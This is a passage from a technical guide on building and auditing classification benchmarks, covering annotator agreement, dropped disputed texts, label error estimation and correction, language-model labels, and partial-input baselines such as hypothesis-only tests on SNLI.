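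They then made the setting harder by giving the annotators different thresholds for "yes", making their answers more consistent, hiding from the model a second number that the annotators used, and making the model's answers partly random. The model still came out ahead in 46 of 54 combinations, and seven of the eight exceptions involved the partly random model. Different thresholds widened the model's lead, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other.

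These are toy settings, and the model does well in them partly because it has the right form for the task. Real models often lack information that people use, which is one reason so many fall short of human agreement. Richie and colleagues also found that agreement and model performance rise and fall together, so low agreement is a reasonable sign that the score will be low, even though it does not cap the score.

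Two papers distinguish a typical person's performance from the best possible score. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) measures typical performance by correlating each rater with the average of the others, and estimates the best possible score as what a model free of individual quirks could reach. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 trained raters judged the speech of language learners. A single rater's fluency scores correlated with the consensus at 0.62. The consensus had a reliability of 0.979, and the highest correlation a perfect model can reach is the square root of that, 0.99. A model that correlated with the consensus at 0.7 would beat the typical rater but still be well below the maximum.

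### Disagreement with a pattern

*Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) warns that a classifier that outscores a realistic simulated human may be learning noise in the dataset. This can happen when annotators' mistakes are not independent. Suppose two annotators both read sarcastic praise as sincere but label everything else correctly, and sarcastic praise makes up 10% of the texts. They agree on every text, so kappa is 1. A model that has learned the same misreading scores 100% against their labels but is right on only 90% of the texts.

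Reidsma and Carletta measured how much this matters in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008). Computational linguists commonly treated a kappa of 0.8 as proof that labels were fit for use, and 0.67 to 0.8 as tolerable. Reidsma and Carletta created 3,000 artificial examples, each with one feature and one of five true labels, then altered the labels to imitate an annotator's errors. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the altered examples and tested it on the other 1,000, against both the altered labels and the true ones. A real project can run only the first test, because it doesn't have the true labels. They repeated this for 200 levels of error, from a kappa of 0 to a kappa of 1, and for eight strengths of the link between feature and label.

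When the errors were random, the network scored higher against the true labels than against the altered ones, even at very low kappas, because it did not learn the unpredictable errors. When the simulated annotator overused the rarest label, the network learned to overuse it too, and scored higher against the altered labels than against the true ones. With a very strong link between feature and label, this happened below a kappa of about 0.55. With moderate and strong links it happened at kappas that the field considered tolerable, and with a weak link it could happen above 0.8.

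The simulation has one feature and one kind of pattern, so its exact thresholds won't apply to a real dataset, but the danger is realistic. In Reidsma and Carletta's example of labelling conversation, one annotator may habitually label "yeah" as agreement while another labels it as a sign of listening. A single kappa value isn't enough to distinguish such a habit from carelessness.

One way to check whether disagreements between annotators are random is to take only the disputed texts and test whether one annotator's label predicts the other's. If it does, the disagreements have a pattern that a model can learn. This test is useless when there are only two labels, because the second label on a disputed text is always the opposite of the first. A builder can instead count how many disagreements go each way. If two annotators disagree on 80 posts and the same person chose "hateful" for 70 of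 them, that person has a lower threshold for calling a post hateful. Finding no pattern with either check doesn't rule out subtler ones, and neither check can catch a mistake that both annotators share.

### What happens when builders drop disputed texts

Dropping disputed texts, as in the Persian tweet dataset, gives cleaner labels but an easier test. Both effects can be large. In the example, two independent annotators who are each 90% accurate agree on 820 texts in 1,000, and 810 of those labels are right. Dropping the other 180 texts raises the share of correct labels from 90% to almost 99%. Agreement on the remaining texts is 100% only because the builder removed the disputed ones.

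The texts that annotators disagree on are mostly the hard ones. Suppose a model is 95% accurate on 800 clear texts and 60% accurate on 200 disputed ones. Its overall accuracy is 88%, and dropping the disputed texts raises it to 95% without any change to the model.

Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues measured this effect in *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), using 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the US election and Black Lives Matter. Five crowd workers judged whether each tweet was offensive. The researchers also collected five new labels for each of 1,173 test tweets from the OffensEval 2020 competition, where most systems had scored an F1 above 0.90, and rescored 81 of the submissions.

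| Tweets on which | F1 of their own classifier | Average F1 of OffensEval submissions |
|---|---|---|
| all five workers agreed | 0.860 | 0.915 |
| four of five agreed | 0.768 | 0.817 |
| three of five agreed | 0.574 | 0.656 |

Only about 10% of the OffensEval tweets fell in the last row, and Leonardelli and colleagues conclude that the competition's scores were probably high because so many of the tweets were clear cases. They also estimate that about 12% of ordinary tweets on their three topics would be that contentious, so the OffensEval test set doesn't seem to have been unusually easy. But a high overall score on it is weak evidence of how well a model handles the contentious tweets.

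Some of the drop in the last row is unavoidable. If 60% of people find a tweet offensive, the majority of a new group of five will find it offensive only 68% of the time, so even a model that always predicted the more common view would match the labels of such tweets no more often than that.

Disputed texts affect training differently. Leonardelli and colleagues got their best results from their own tweets, an F1 of 0.755, by training on those with at least four votes on one side. Adding the three-to-two tweets lowered it slightly, to 0.745. The disputed labels were still useful, since a model trained only on them reached 0.639, compared with 0.505 when the researchers replaced the labels with random ones. A builder can therefore leave disputed texts out of the training portion with little effect on the score, but should keep them in the test portion and report the score on them separately.

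*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) describes the usual practice of using agreement as a proxy for difficulty and excluding texts past some threshold. It is better to find out why people disagreed before filtering anything, and to improve the guidelines if they missed an edge case, as *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) advises.

Benchmark builders who want a harder test often keep only the texts that a strong model gets wrong. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that the stronger the model used for this, the less annotators agreed on the labels of the remaining texts. A low score on such a test may reflect doubtful labels as much as weak models.

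### Texts on which competent readers differ

Everything so far assumes that each text has a right answer. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that this is often false, because people's tastes differ and a text can have several plausible readings. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, collected 50 judgments for each of a set of sentence pairs, asking whether the second sentence follows from the first. The disagreements often persisted as they added raters and varied how much context the raters saw.

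Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions*, collected 100 labels each for pairs from two standard datasets on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. The new majority contradicted the old label for 25% of the pairs from one dataset and 32% from the other. In one pair, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and three of the five original annotators said she must be listening to music. Of the 100 new annotators, 93 said that this could not be known, so the original label was a mistake that more annotators corrected. In another pair, the new annotators split 50 to 50 on whether a person gliding under a large parachute is falling to safety, so that pair has no single right answer.

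Agreement between annotators can't be used for quality control in this kind of project, since a careful annotator may disagree with most others. Nie and colleagues instead mixed in examples on which more than 95% of earlier annotators had agreed, and blocked anyone who scored below 75% on them. This catches careless work without excluding people for unusual but honest readings.

The models they tested were nearly perfect on the examples with high agreement and barely better than guessing on those with low agreement. For the latter, accuracy against one label is a bad measure, so they compared each model's probabilities with the spread of human answers. The usual measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p is the human distribution, q the model's, and m the average of the two, then

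divergence = ½ Σ p × log₂(p ÷ m) + ½ Σ q × log₂(q ÷ m),

where each sum runs over the labels. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If people split 50 to 50 and a model is certain of one answer, the divergence is 0.31. Both a certain model and one that answers 50 to 50 may get the same accuracy on that text, but only the second has described what people think. Nie and colleagues found that a model's accuracy was a poor guide to how well it did this. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses the same 100-label data to test newer language models in this way.

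The spread of answers also sets a ceiling on model accuracy, which agreement between annotators does not. If 60 people in 100 call a comment angry, any single answer will match a randomly chosen person's at most 60% of the time. Averaging the share of the most common answer over all texts gives the highest accuracy that any model can reach against randomly chosen annotators.

Most datasets have only about three labels per text, so the share of annotators who chose the most common label tends to overstate agreement. If people are evenly split on a comment, three annotators will be unanimous a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise, so this share will average 75% instead of the true 50%. In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) studied how much this matters for GoEmotions, a dataset of comments labelled for emotion by an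 average of 3.4 annotators each. Inoshita estimated the ceiling from half of each comment's annotators and scored the classifier on the other half, because using the same labels for both would be circular.

With the emotions grouped into seven classes, the classifier was wrong 38.8% of the time. Estimates of the share of that error that no model could remove ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the statistical method. A share above 100% would mean that the classifier had beaten the best possible score, so Inoshita rightly treats it as a sign that the estimate is off. The only conclusion that held in every check was that at least about a third of the error is unavoidable. Three labels per text are therefore not enough to show that scores on a benchmark have reached their ceiling.

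### Reading agreement and accuracy together

The model's score and the agreement between annotators can be compared only on the same scale. If only 5% of texts are positive, a model with 92% accuracy may have a kappa of 0.16 against the labels, well below a kappa of 0.80 between annotators. Agreement should also be measured before anyone discusses, settles or discards the disputed texts.

If model accuracy and annotator agreement are both high, the labels are repeatable and the model can reproduce them. A sound benchmark gives this result, but so does one whose annotators share a misreading or whose classes differ in some superficial way, because neither fault lowers accuracy or agreement.

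When annotators agree closely but a model's accuracy is low, the cause is usually the model. It may be weak or short of training data, as the English tweet classifier was, or it may lack information the annotators had, such as the rest of the conversation. People can do the task consistently, and the benchmark can still measure progress.

When annotators agree little but a model's accuracy is high, the mismatch needs an explanation before anyone relies on the score. The cause may be harmless, such as a majority vote that cancelled out random slips, or a rare class that lowered kappa and raised accuracy. It is a problem if the builder dropped the disputed texts or if the labels reflect one person's habits, which is possible in the translational research study because its lead author settled the disputes. Scoring the model separately on the disputed texts, and against each annotator's own labels,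 helps to distinguish these causes.

When the model's score and the agreement between annotators are both low, the most useful next step is to have annotators relabel some texts they have already seen. In Mozetič and colleagues' data, the main annotator of the Spanish tweets had an alpha of only 0.244 with their own earlier labels, and the classifier was barely better than chance. Most of the 275,000 Spanish labels were wasted effort. Two annotators supplied over 90% of the labels for the German tweets. Their alphas with themselves were 0.59 and 0.76, but agreement between annotators was only 0.34, so each was applying a different standard fairly consistently. In that case, the builder has to decide whether the guidelines should settle the difference, or whether both readings are legitimate and the benchmark should score models against the spread of labels.

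## Checking the labels for errors

Annotators can agree on a wrong label, so a builder also has to find out how many labels are wrong. A model's score gives part of the answer for one kind of error. Suppose there are two classes, and every label has the same chance r of being wrong, regardless of the text. The match-rate formula from the last section then gives, for a model with true accuracy a,

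measured accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r.

When r is below one half, measured accuracy rises with a, and a perfect model gets 1 − r. So if a model scores 97% on fresh test texts, at most about 3% of the labels can be random errors. This limit is looser for a small test set. At the lower end of the 95% range for accuracy, the limit is about 4% if the model gets 970 out of 1,000 correct, and about 6% if it gets 194 out of 200.

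The limit holds only if the errors are unrelated to the text and to the model's own mistakes. The training portion also must not contain copies of the test texts, because a model that has memorised a text with its wrong label is marked correct when it repeats that label. A low score does not show whether the labels are wrong, since 80% could mean that a fifth of them are wrong or that the model is weak.

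If the label error rate r is known, the true accuracy is a = (measured accuracy − r) ÷ (1 − 2r). With 5% random label errors, a measured accuracy of 92% implies a true accuracy of 96.7%. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, used the same assumptions to work out how many imperfectly labelled test texts are worth one perfectly labelled text. For a 90%-accurate model and a 5% label error rate, the answer is about 1.65.

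### Why a model can be more accurate than its labels

As Reidsma and Carletta's simulation showed, a model need not learn the random errors in its training labels. Suppose 90% of the reviews that contain a certain phrase are positive, and random mistakes flip 20% of all labels. The share of these reviews labelled positive falls to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. "Positive" is still the more common label, so a model that learns the most common label for each kind of text still gives the same answer. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) states that, in general, flips at any rate below one half leave the more probable label in place. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) extends this to K classes, proving that certain neural networks approach the best possible accuracy as the training data grows if the rate of random errors is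 below (K − 1) ÷ K, which is 75% for four classes.

Real training sets are finite, so label errors lower accuracy somewhat. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a model to choose among named options for a message, such as which department should handle it. A language model had written and labelled all 2,818 training messages and 1,065 test messages. The trained model was 86.9% accurate. When Khan and Misri replaced 40% of the training labels with random wrong ones and left the test labels unchanged, accuracy fell by 8.7 points, to about 78%. The model was still much more accurate than its training labels, only about 60% of which were still right.

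On the same dataset, a model that memorises errors in its training labels can score much lower than one that ignores them. *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* (2019) gives a formula for the test accuracy of networks that reproduce the errors at the rate they occur. With two classes and 20% of labels randomly wrong in both the training and test portions, such a network scores 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, while one that ignores the errors scores 80%.

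### Errors that a model can learn

Khan and Misri also tried errors with a pattern, replacing 20% of the training labels with the option that models most often confused with the right one. This lowered accuracy by 7.4 points, compared with 3.4 for random errors at the same rate, and left the model no more accurate than its training labels. They ran each condition only once, but the gap is large and has a simple explanation. Each option was always mislabeled as the same other option, so the model learned the errors and lost accuracy only because the test labels did not contain them.

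BERT, a pretrained language model often used for text classification, shows an even bigger difference. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (2022), its accuracy fell by only about 10% when the researchers made 70% of the labels wrong at random, but by up to 35% on a Hausa dataset where automatic rules had assigned the labels and about half were wrong.

Human labeling mistakes have patterns too. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) compared two sets of labels from Web users for 80,476 emails with the careful labels of the people who built the collection. Each set was wrong on almost 7% of the emails. If the mistakes had been independent, both sets would have been wrong on about 380 emails, but the paper's published counts show that both were wrong on 1,467. Some emails are evidently hard for people to label correctly, and a filter may well get them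 wrong too.

When the model's mistakes are related to the labeller's, the formula above no longer applies. In an example from Cormack and Kołcz, a filter that is wrong on 0.5% of emails is scored against labels that are wrong on 6%, and its measured error can be anywhere from 5.5% to 6.5%. For a filter that is wrong on 1% of emails, the range is 5% to 7%, so the worse filter can have the lower measured error. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that accuracy on imperfect labels is certain to rank models correctly only when the label errors are random and equally common for every kind of text.

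### When the labels come from a rule

The extreme case is a dataset in which a program assigned every label. In *Dynamic Associations Between Public Risk Perception and Behavioral Responses on Weibo*, Wang and Fan (2026) collected 31,102 posts about the floods that hit northern China in 2023. They wanted to identify posts that expressed any of five perceptions: that the flood was severe, that the writer could be affected, that the situation was uncertain, that the authorities and rescuers could be trusted, and that they could not. They made a dictionary of 311 terms, with a list for each perception, and a post got a label if it contained a term from that label's list.

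They then trained BERT on 1,600 of these posts and tested it on 400 others. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.740, but the test labels came from the same dictionary. A high score in such a test shows that BERT can work out which words are on the lists, and it would be just as high if the lists were bad.

To check the labels, two people independently coded a separate sample of 900 posts without seeing the dictionary's or BERT's output. Measured against the labels they settled on, the dictionary had a macro-F1 of 0.517 and BERT had 0.492.

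| Perception | Dictionary's F1 against people | BERT's F1 against people |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.861 | 0.845 |
| Susceptibility | 0.638 | 0.548 |
| Uncertainty | 0.439 | 0.347 |
| Positive trust | 0.416 | 0.371 |
| Negative trust | 0.229 | 0.349 |

Words such as "serious" and "disaster" are good signs that a post describes a severe flood, so both methods labelled severity well. Distrust is harder to spot from single words. Judging by the published precision and recall, the dictionary labelled about 280 of the 900 posts as distrustful, but only 37 of those were. The false alarms included general anger, rhetorical questions, and news reports that mentioned official failures without endorsing the criticism.

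The fall from 0.740 to 0.492 makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Wang and Fan deliberately added rare cases to the 900 posts, along with posts on which their methods disagreed, so the scores don't estimate performance on the whole collection. The human reference was also unreliable for distrust, which one coder saw in 17 posts and the other in 56. But only the blind coding could show which of the five labels were usable. Wang and Fan were right to treat BERT as a robustness check rather than as validation, and to call their findings on distrust exploratory.

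### Labels from language models

A language model's labels are better than a word list's, but training and testing on them is circular in the same way. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested two language models on a subjective task with 20 possible labels. Llama's average F1 was 0.44 against majority votes from crowd workers and 0.62 against labels from GPT-4. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the crowd workers, so the two models agreed more with each other than either did with people. Having people review the model's suggestions doesn't solve this, because using the reviewed labels as the reference also significantly inflated the models' scores.

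Bad machine labels can go unnoticed. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) reports that a classifier trained on labels from a small language model reached 66.05% on a set of e-commerce texts, compared with 96.26% for one trained on the dataset's own labels. It also found systematic failures on rare classes in two other datasets. A builder with only the machine labels could not have seen either problem.

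A fair test of machine-made training labels scores models on test labels from a different source. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, had leading language models relabel a standard training corpus for word sense disambiguation, the task of deciding which meaning a word has in a sentence. They retrained three older systems on the new labels, without changing the systems' design, and scored them on test sets that had not been relabelled. The systems improved by several F1 points, which is good evidence that the new labels were better. Sharma and colleagues' results are weaker evidence of label quality because they scored each model against labels from the same source as its training labels.

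### Measuring the error rate

The direct way to find the label error rate is to have people relabel a random sample of the test texts using the written guidelines. These people should not have worked on the original labels, and they should not see those labels or any model's suggestions.

Checkers make mistakes too, so some of their disagreements with the dataset will be their own errors. If 3% of the dataset's labels are wrong and a checker is independently wrong on 5% of texts, the two will differ on 0.03 × 0.95 + 0.97 × 0.05, or 7.7%, of texts. Someone else has to settle each disagreement, seeing the two labels in random order without knowing which is the dataset's. This still misses errors that the checker and the dataset share, so two checkers are better than one.

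The builder should sample each class separately, since a small class can be full of errors without changing the overall error rate much. The table shows an invented audit of 10,000 posts.

| Dataset's label | Posts | Posts checked | Labels found wrong | Error rate (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 9,000 | 300 | 6 | 2% (0.9% to 4.3%) |
| Hateful | 1,000 | 300 | 60 | 20% (15.9% to 24.9%) |
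| All | 10,000 | 600 | | 3.8% (2.3% to 5.3%) |

The last row weights each class's error rate by the class's size, giving 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. Dividing the 66 errors by the 600 posts would give 11%, which is far too high because hateful posts are overrepresented in the sample. If these estimates are exact, a perfect model would be 96.2% accurate against the dataset's labels but would have an F1 of only 81% on the hateful class. The builder should also read the errors to see what they have in common. If the 60 posts wrongly labelled hateful all quote other people's insults, a model will learn that pattern, which is worse than 60 unrelated mistakes.

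The error rate an audit finds depends on the definition the checkers use. Bozzolan, Calzavara and Cazzaro (2026), in *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements*, checked 200 random sites from an existing dataset of government websites. Only 138 fitted the dataset's published definition, which would make 31% of the labels wrong. Many of the rest were official sites that the definition had not anticipated, such as a state egg commission's. Under a better definition, 183 sites qualified, and 16 of the other 17 were not governmental in any real sense. Counting those 16 as errors gives a rate of 8% (95% confidence interval 5.0% to 12.6%).

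For their own dataset, Bozzolan and colleagues checked 200 of the sites they had labelled non-governmental and found 196 correct. They describe the four errors as negligible, but the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 5%. Every site in the sample had the same label, so the checkers knew which answer to expect. Mixing in sites from the other class would have prevented this.

### Searching where models disagree with the labels

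Random checking is slow when errors are rare. If 2% of the labels in a dataset are wrong, someone has to read about 5,000 randomly chosen texts to find 100 errors. Starting with the texts where a model's prediction differs from the label takes less reading.

Confident learning is a widely used method for finding wrong labels. The builder splits the data into parts and trains a model repeatedly, leaving out a different part each time, so that every text gets class probabilities from a model that was not trained on it. From these probabilities, the method estimates how many texts of each class have each wrong label. It then scores each text by the probability of its given label minus that of the most likely other label. If it estimates 500 errors, it flags the 500 texts with the lowest scores for people to check.

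Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied a method that flags likely label errors to ten popular datasets of images, text and audio. Five crowd workers reviewed each flagged item that was checked, and an item counted as an error if fewer than three of them supported its label. On average, 51% of the checked items were errors, which put the average error rate across the ten datasets at 3.3% or more. For the IMDB film reviews, used to test sentiment classifiers, the method flagged 1,310 of 25,000 test reviews and the workers rejected 725 labels, or 2.9% of the test set. Most workers chose the opposite label for only 173 of those 725 reviews. They reached no majority on the other 552, so most of the "errors" were probably mixed reviews.

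These rates are lower bounds, because nobody checked the items that the method hadn't flagged. Northcutt and colleagues had experts review random samples of flagged and unflagged images from ImageNet, a large image collection. The experts found problems with 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the unflagged ones. The unflagged images made up 89% of the collection, so they held most of the errors. Counting them raised the estimated error rate from 6% to nearly 20%, although more than half of the problems among unflagged images were pictures that also fitted another label. Benchmark builders can do the same by checking random samples from both groups and weighting each group's error rate by its size. This gives an unbiased estimate and still finds errors with little checking.

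Using more models doesn't remove the need for the second sample. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used a complete human relabelling of the same images, which found 11.1% of the labels wrong. Of the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, 61% were mislabelled. Checking only those images would be efficient, but it would find only about a fifth of the label errors. Keeping only the items that models fail is a common way to make a benchmark harder. In Guo's study, it picked out label errors about as well as ranking the images by the models' average confidence in the label.

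### A language model as second annotator

A language model that has not been trained on the dataset can label every text for very little money, so the labels it disagrees with are a convenient place to start checking. Khan and Misri used a model from a different family to relabel their test messages, and it disagreed with 3.5% of the labels. These disagreements were useful leads, since their trained classifier was wrong on 39.9% of the disputed messages and 12.2% of the others. In 16 of 33 disagreements over which option to choose, the second model named the option most easily confused with the original, the kind of error that did the most damage in their training experiments.

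A disagreement rate of 3.5% may overstate or understate the error rate, because either model may be wrong when they disagree and both may be wrong when they agree. The original labels had already passed a check in which a language model chose an option without seeing the intended answer. As Khan and Misri point out, that check cannot catch an error that the checking model shares with the model that wrote the messages. Using a different family of models helps, but models from different families may still share errors because they learn from much the same text.

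Language models can also accept too many wrong labels. Tsymbalov (2025), in *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation*, studied a company's classifier that sorts customer messages into about 250 types of request. Experts judged whether each of its labels was right, and Tsymbalov compared their judgments with those of the company's regular annotators and several language models. Llama 3.3 caught 46% of the wrong labels, while the annotators caught 83%.

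Llama's overall accuracy was nevertheless higher, at 87% against the annotators' 80%. It accepted 97% of the correct labels, and most of the labels were correct. The published recalls imply that about 80% of the labels Llama judged were correct, compared with about 60% of those the annotators judged, so the two accuracies aren't directly comparable. Keeping only Llama's confident answers raised the share of wrong labels it caught to 86%, but left 43% of the messages unjudged.

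Newer models will probably catch more label errors, but a builder should measure this by planting some known errors in the dataset. If the dataset is public, the language model may have been trained on the texts with their labels, in which case its agreement with the labels is partly memorization.

### What relabelling does to scores and rankings

Correcting labels doesn't always change which model looks best. Northcutt and colleagues rescored 34 image models after fixing the errors they had found in ImageNet. The overall ranking barely changed, but the ranking on the mislabelled images alone nearly reversed. The model that matched the original wrong labels most often fell from 1st to 29th, and the one that matched them least often rose from 34th to 1st. Larger models had learned more of the systematic errors. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that if mislabelled images were about six percentage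 points more common, a small model would outperform a larger one from the same family.

Label errors matter more when models' accuracy is nearly perfect. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave questions from 15 popular benchmarks to several language models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong labels, removed ambiguous or contradictory questions, and called the results "platinum" benchmarks. The table gives four examples.

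| Benchmark | Questions examined | Bad or mislabelled | Share of models' errors due to these |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (school arithmetic) | 300 | 30 | 77% |
| TabFact (claims about tables) | 200 | 30 | 75% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 10% |
| MMLU high school mathematics | 270 | 2 | 5% |

Even when models reach about 95% accuracy, their remaining errors can be real mistakes rather than label noise, contrary to a common assumption. The remaining errors on SVAMP were mostly label noise, but those on the Winograd questions were nearly all real mistakes. The counts of bad questions are lower bounds, because the inspection missed any bad question that every model answered in line with its label.

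Philippov and colleagues ran a similar search on a word-sense test set but checked the results more strictly. Three lexicographers independently reviewed the items that a panel of models had flagged, and a change needed two of the three votes. They changed 211 labels and removed 56 items. The leading models then scored about 95%, with no statistically detectable difference between the top three model families. The lexicographers agreed only moderately on the hardest items (Fleiss' kappa was 0.537), so some of the remaining errors have no clear correction.

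Rankings are least trustworthy when many labels are wrong. BIRD is a benchmark for programs that turn questions into database queries, and *SALUS* (2026) estimates that 37% of BIRD's development set is wrong. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) rescored 16 systems on a corrected subset. On average, 16.4 answers per system went from being marked wrong to being marked right, 8.0 went the other way, and the order of the systems changed significantly.

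BIRD's official ranking uses a hidden test set, which might have fewer annotation errors than the development set. *SALUS* compared the rankings on the two sets and found that systems too close to separate on the development set usually kept their order on the hidden one. The rank correlation was 0.664, whereas a clean and independent test set should have given about 0.41. The same annotation errors in both sets could explain the higher correlation, but so could small, real differences between the systems. Only an audit of the hidden labels would show whether they contain those errors.

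## Training models on part of the input

Even a benchmark whose labels are all correct can contain shortcuts. To look for them, a builder can hide part of every example, train a classifier on what remains and see how much the score drops. Researchers call this a partial-input baseline. It is one of several baselines that need few resources, listed here roughly in order of how much of the input the model sees.

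| Baseline | What the model sees | What a score close to the full model's implies |
|---|---|---|
| Majority class | Only the label counts | The class shares account for the score |
| Length and formatting | Word count, punctuation, layout, position | The classes differ in how people wrote, collected or processed the texts |
| Metadata | Source, author, date, topic | The labels follow where the texts came from |
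| Bag of words | The words of each text, without their order | Vocabulary is enough |
| One half of a text pair | For example, an answer without its question | The task does not require comparing the two texts |
| Small share of the training data | Complete texts, but few of them | The useful patterns are simple and common, or the model already knew the task |

Whether a baseline is close to the full model depends on where both start. Suppose the majority-class baseline is 50%, a model that sees only word counts gets 80%, and the full model gets 95%. Length then accounts for 30 of the 45 points gained over the majority class, or two thirds. In general,

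share of the gain = (baseline − majority class) ÷ (full model − majority class).

A low share is reassuring only if the builder tuned the baseline as carefully as the main model.

Simple rules can still do well on recent benchmarks. Several benchmarks for AI agents ask a model to find the step where a failed run went wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested rules that use a step's position and ignore its content. In one benchmark, only 11.1% of the failures had a decisive step that replaying the run could verify, and the other labels followed a convention. Where few failures have a decisive step, the labelled step is nearly always the point where the agent gave up, so a rule that always picks the last step is almost always right. On the verified failures alone, position was nearly useless for finding the decisive step.

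Formatting also reveals the label in some datasets for detecting machine-written text, and in the ISOT fake news dataset the subject field alone separates real stories from fake ones.

### How much a bag of words can do

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, trained a transformer to flag Polish texts for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. They compared it with a logistic regression that used only the frequencies of words, word pairs and short strings of characters. On validation texts from the same pool as the training data, the logistic regression had a macro-F1 of 0.868 and the transformer had 0.911. They conclude that, within that pool, the task is largely a matter of vocabulary.

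Both models did much worse on 520 outside prompts, most of them written as instructions to a chatbot. Macro-F1 fell to 0.462 for the bag-of-words model and 0.496 for the transformer, which kept only a small lead. Some of the drop comes from the outside set itself, since 97% of its prompts concern crime and its test split has only four vulgar ones. The cut-offs also suited the original data better. With cut-offs tuned on part of the outside set, the transformer reached 0.699, but those cut-offs flagged every harmless text as crime. The validation score of 0.911 was a poor guide to performance on these prompts. The bag-of-words model's validation result was an early sign that the validation texts could be classified with little use of word order.

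### Sentence pairs with one sentence missing

The best-known partial-input result concerns SNLI, the balanced dataset of sentence pairs. Its task, called natural language inference, is to decide how one sentence (the hypothesis) relates to another (the premise). In 2015 SNLI's builders showed crowd workers photo captions as premises and asked them to write three hypotheses for each: one definitely true (entailment), one possibly true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction). Each hypothesis therefore came with its label. MultiNLI, a successor, used the same method with more varied sources, such as fiction and telephone speech.

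Because the label describes how the premise and hypothesis relate, a model that sees only the hypothesis should do little better than guess. Several groups tested this in 2018. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained an off-the-shelf classifier on only the words and word pairs of the hypotheses (*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, 2018). It labelled 67% of SNLI's test pairs correctly and about 53% of MultiNLI's, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34% to 35%. The best full model they tested scored 86.5% on SNLI, so the hypothesis-only classifier achieved 63% of that model's improvement over the baseline.

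The cues came from the habits of workers who had to write many sentences quickly. For a true hypothesis, they often made the caption vaguer, replacing "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". For one that might be true, they added a purpose or cause missing from the caption. For a false one, they used a negation or an activity, such as sleeping, that ruled out the one in the picture. Length was also a cue, since half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words were neutral and about half of those with five words or fewer were entailments.

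The instructions probably encouraged some of these habits. Their example described two dogs running through a field. It gave "There are animals outdoors" as the true hypothesis and a sentence about puppies running "to catch a stick" as the possible one. "Animal" and "outdoors" both became strong signs of entailment.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, searched the hypotheses for phrases that went with one label more than half the time. Only 4% of SNLI's 550,000 training pairs contained no such phrase. They also trained InferSent, an older neural network that starts with little more than word meanings, on a random 4% of the pairs. Its accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 84.5% after training on all the pairs. On test pairs whose strongest phrases all pointed to the right label, it scored 93.8% with the small sample and 97.2% with the full data. On pairs whose phrases all pointed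 to a wrong label, it scored 48.7% and 58.9%. The model had learned the phrases from very little data, and the remaining data mostly improved its accuracy on the harder pairs. The same experiment would be harder to interpret with a modern pretrained model, which may already be able to do the task before it is trained on any examples.

Gururangan and colleagues also divided the test pairs by whether their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled them correctly. The best full model scored 93.4% on the pairs the classifier got right and 72.7% on the others, which they took to mean that full models relied heavily on the cues. They may have been right about those models, but the split alone can't prove it, because pairs that one classifier gets wrong are more likely to be ambiguous or mislabelled, which lowers any model's score. Later models also narrowed the gap. RoBERTa, a pretrained language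 model, scored 82.7% on the pairs the classifier got wrong in Liu and colleagues' tests.

Deleting the easy pairs is a poor fix. If a builder removes every contradiction whose hypothesis contains "no", the word remains only in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a cue for those labels. Gururangan and colleagues suggest spreading the cues evenly over the labels instead.

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) extended the test to ten datasets, and their hypothesis-only model beat the majority-class baseline on six. The table shows five of the ten.

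| Dataset | How its builders made it | Majority class | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote the hypotheses | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| SciTail | Software paired sentences and workers labelled them | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| SPR | Software turned older annotations into sentences | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| SICK | Rules altered sentences and workers labelled the pairs | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| DPR | Software replaced a pronoun with the right or wrong noun | 50.0% | 50.0% |

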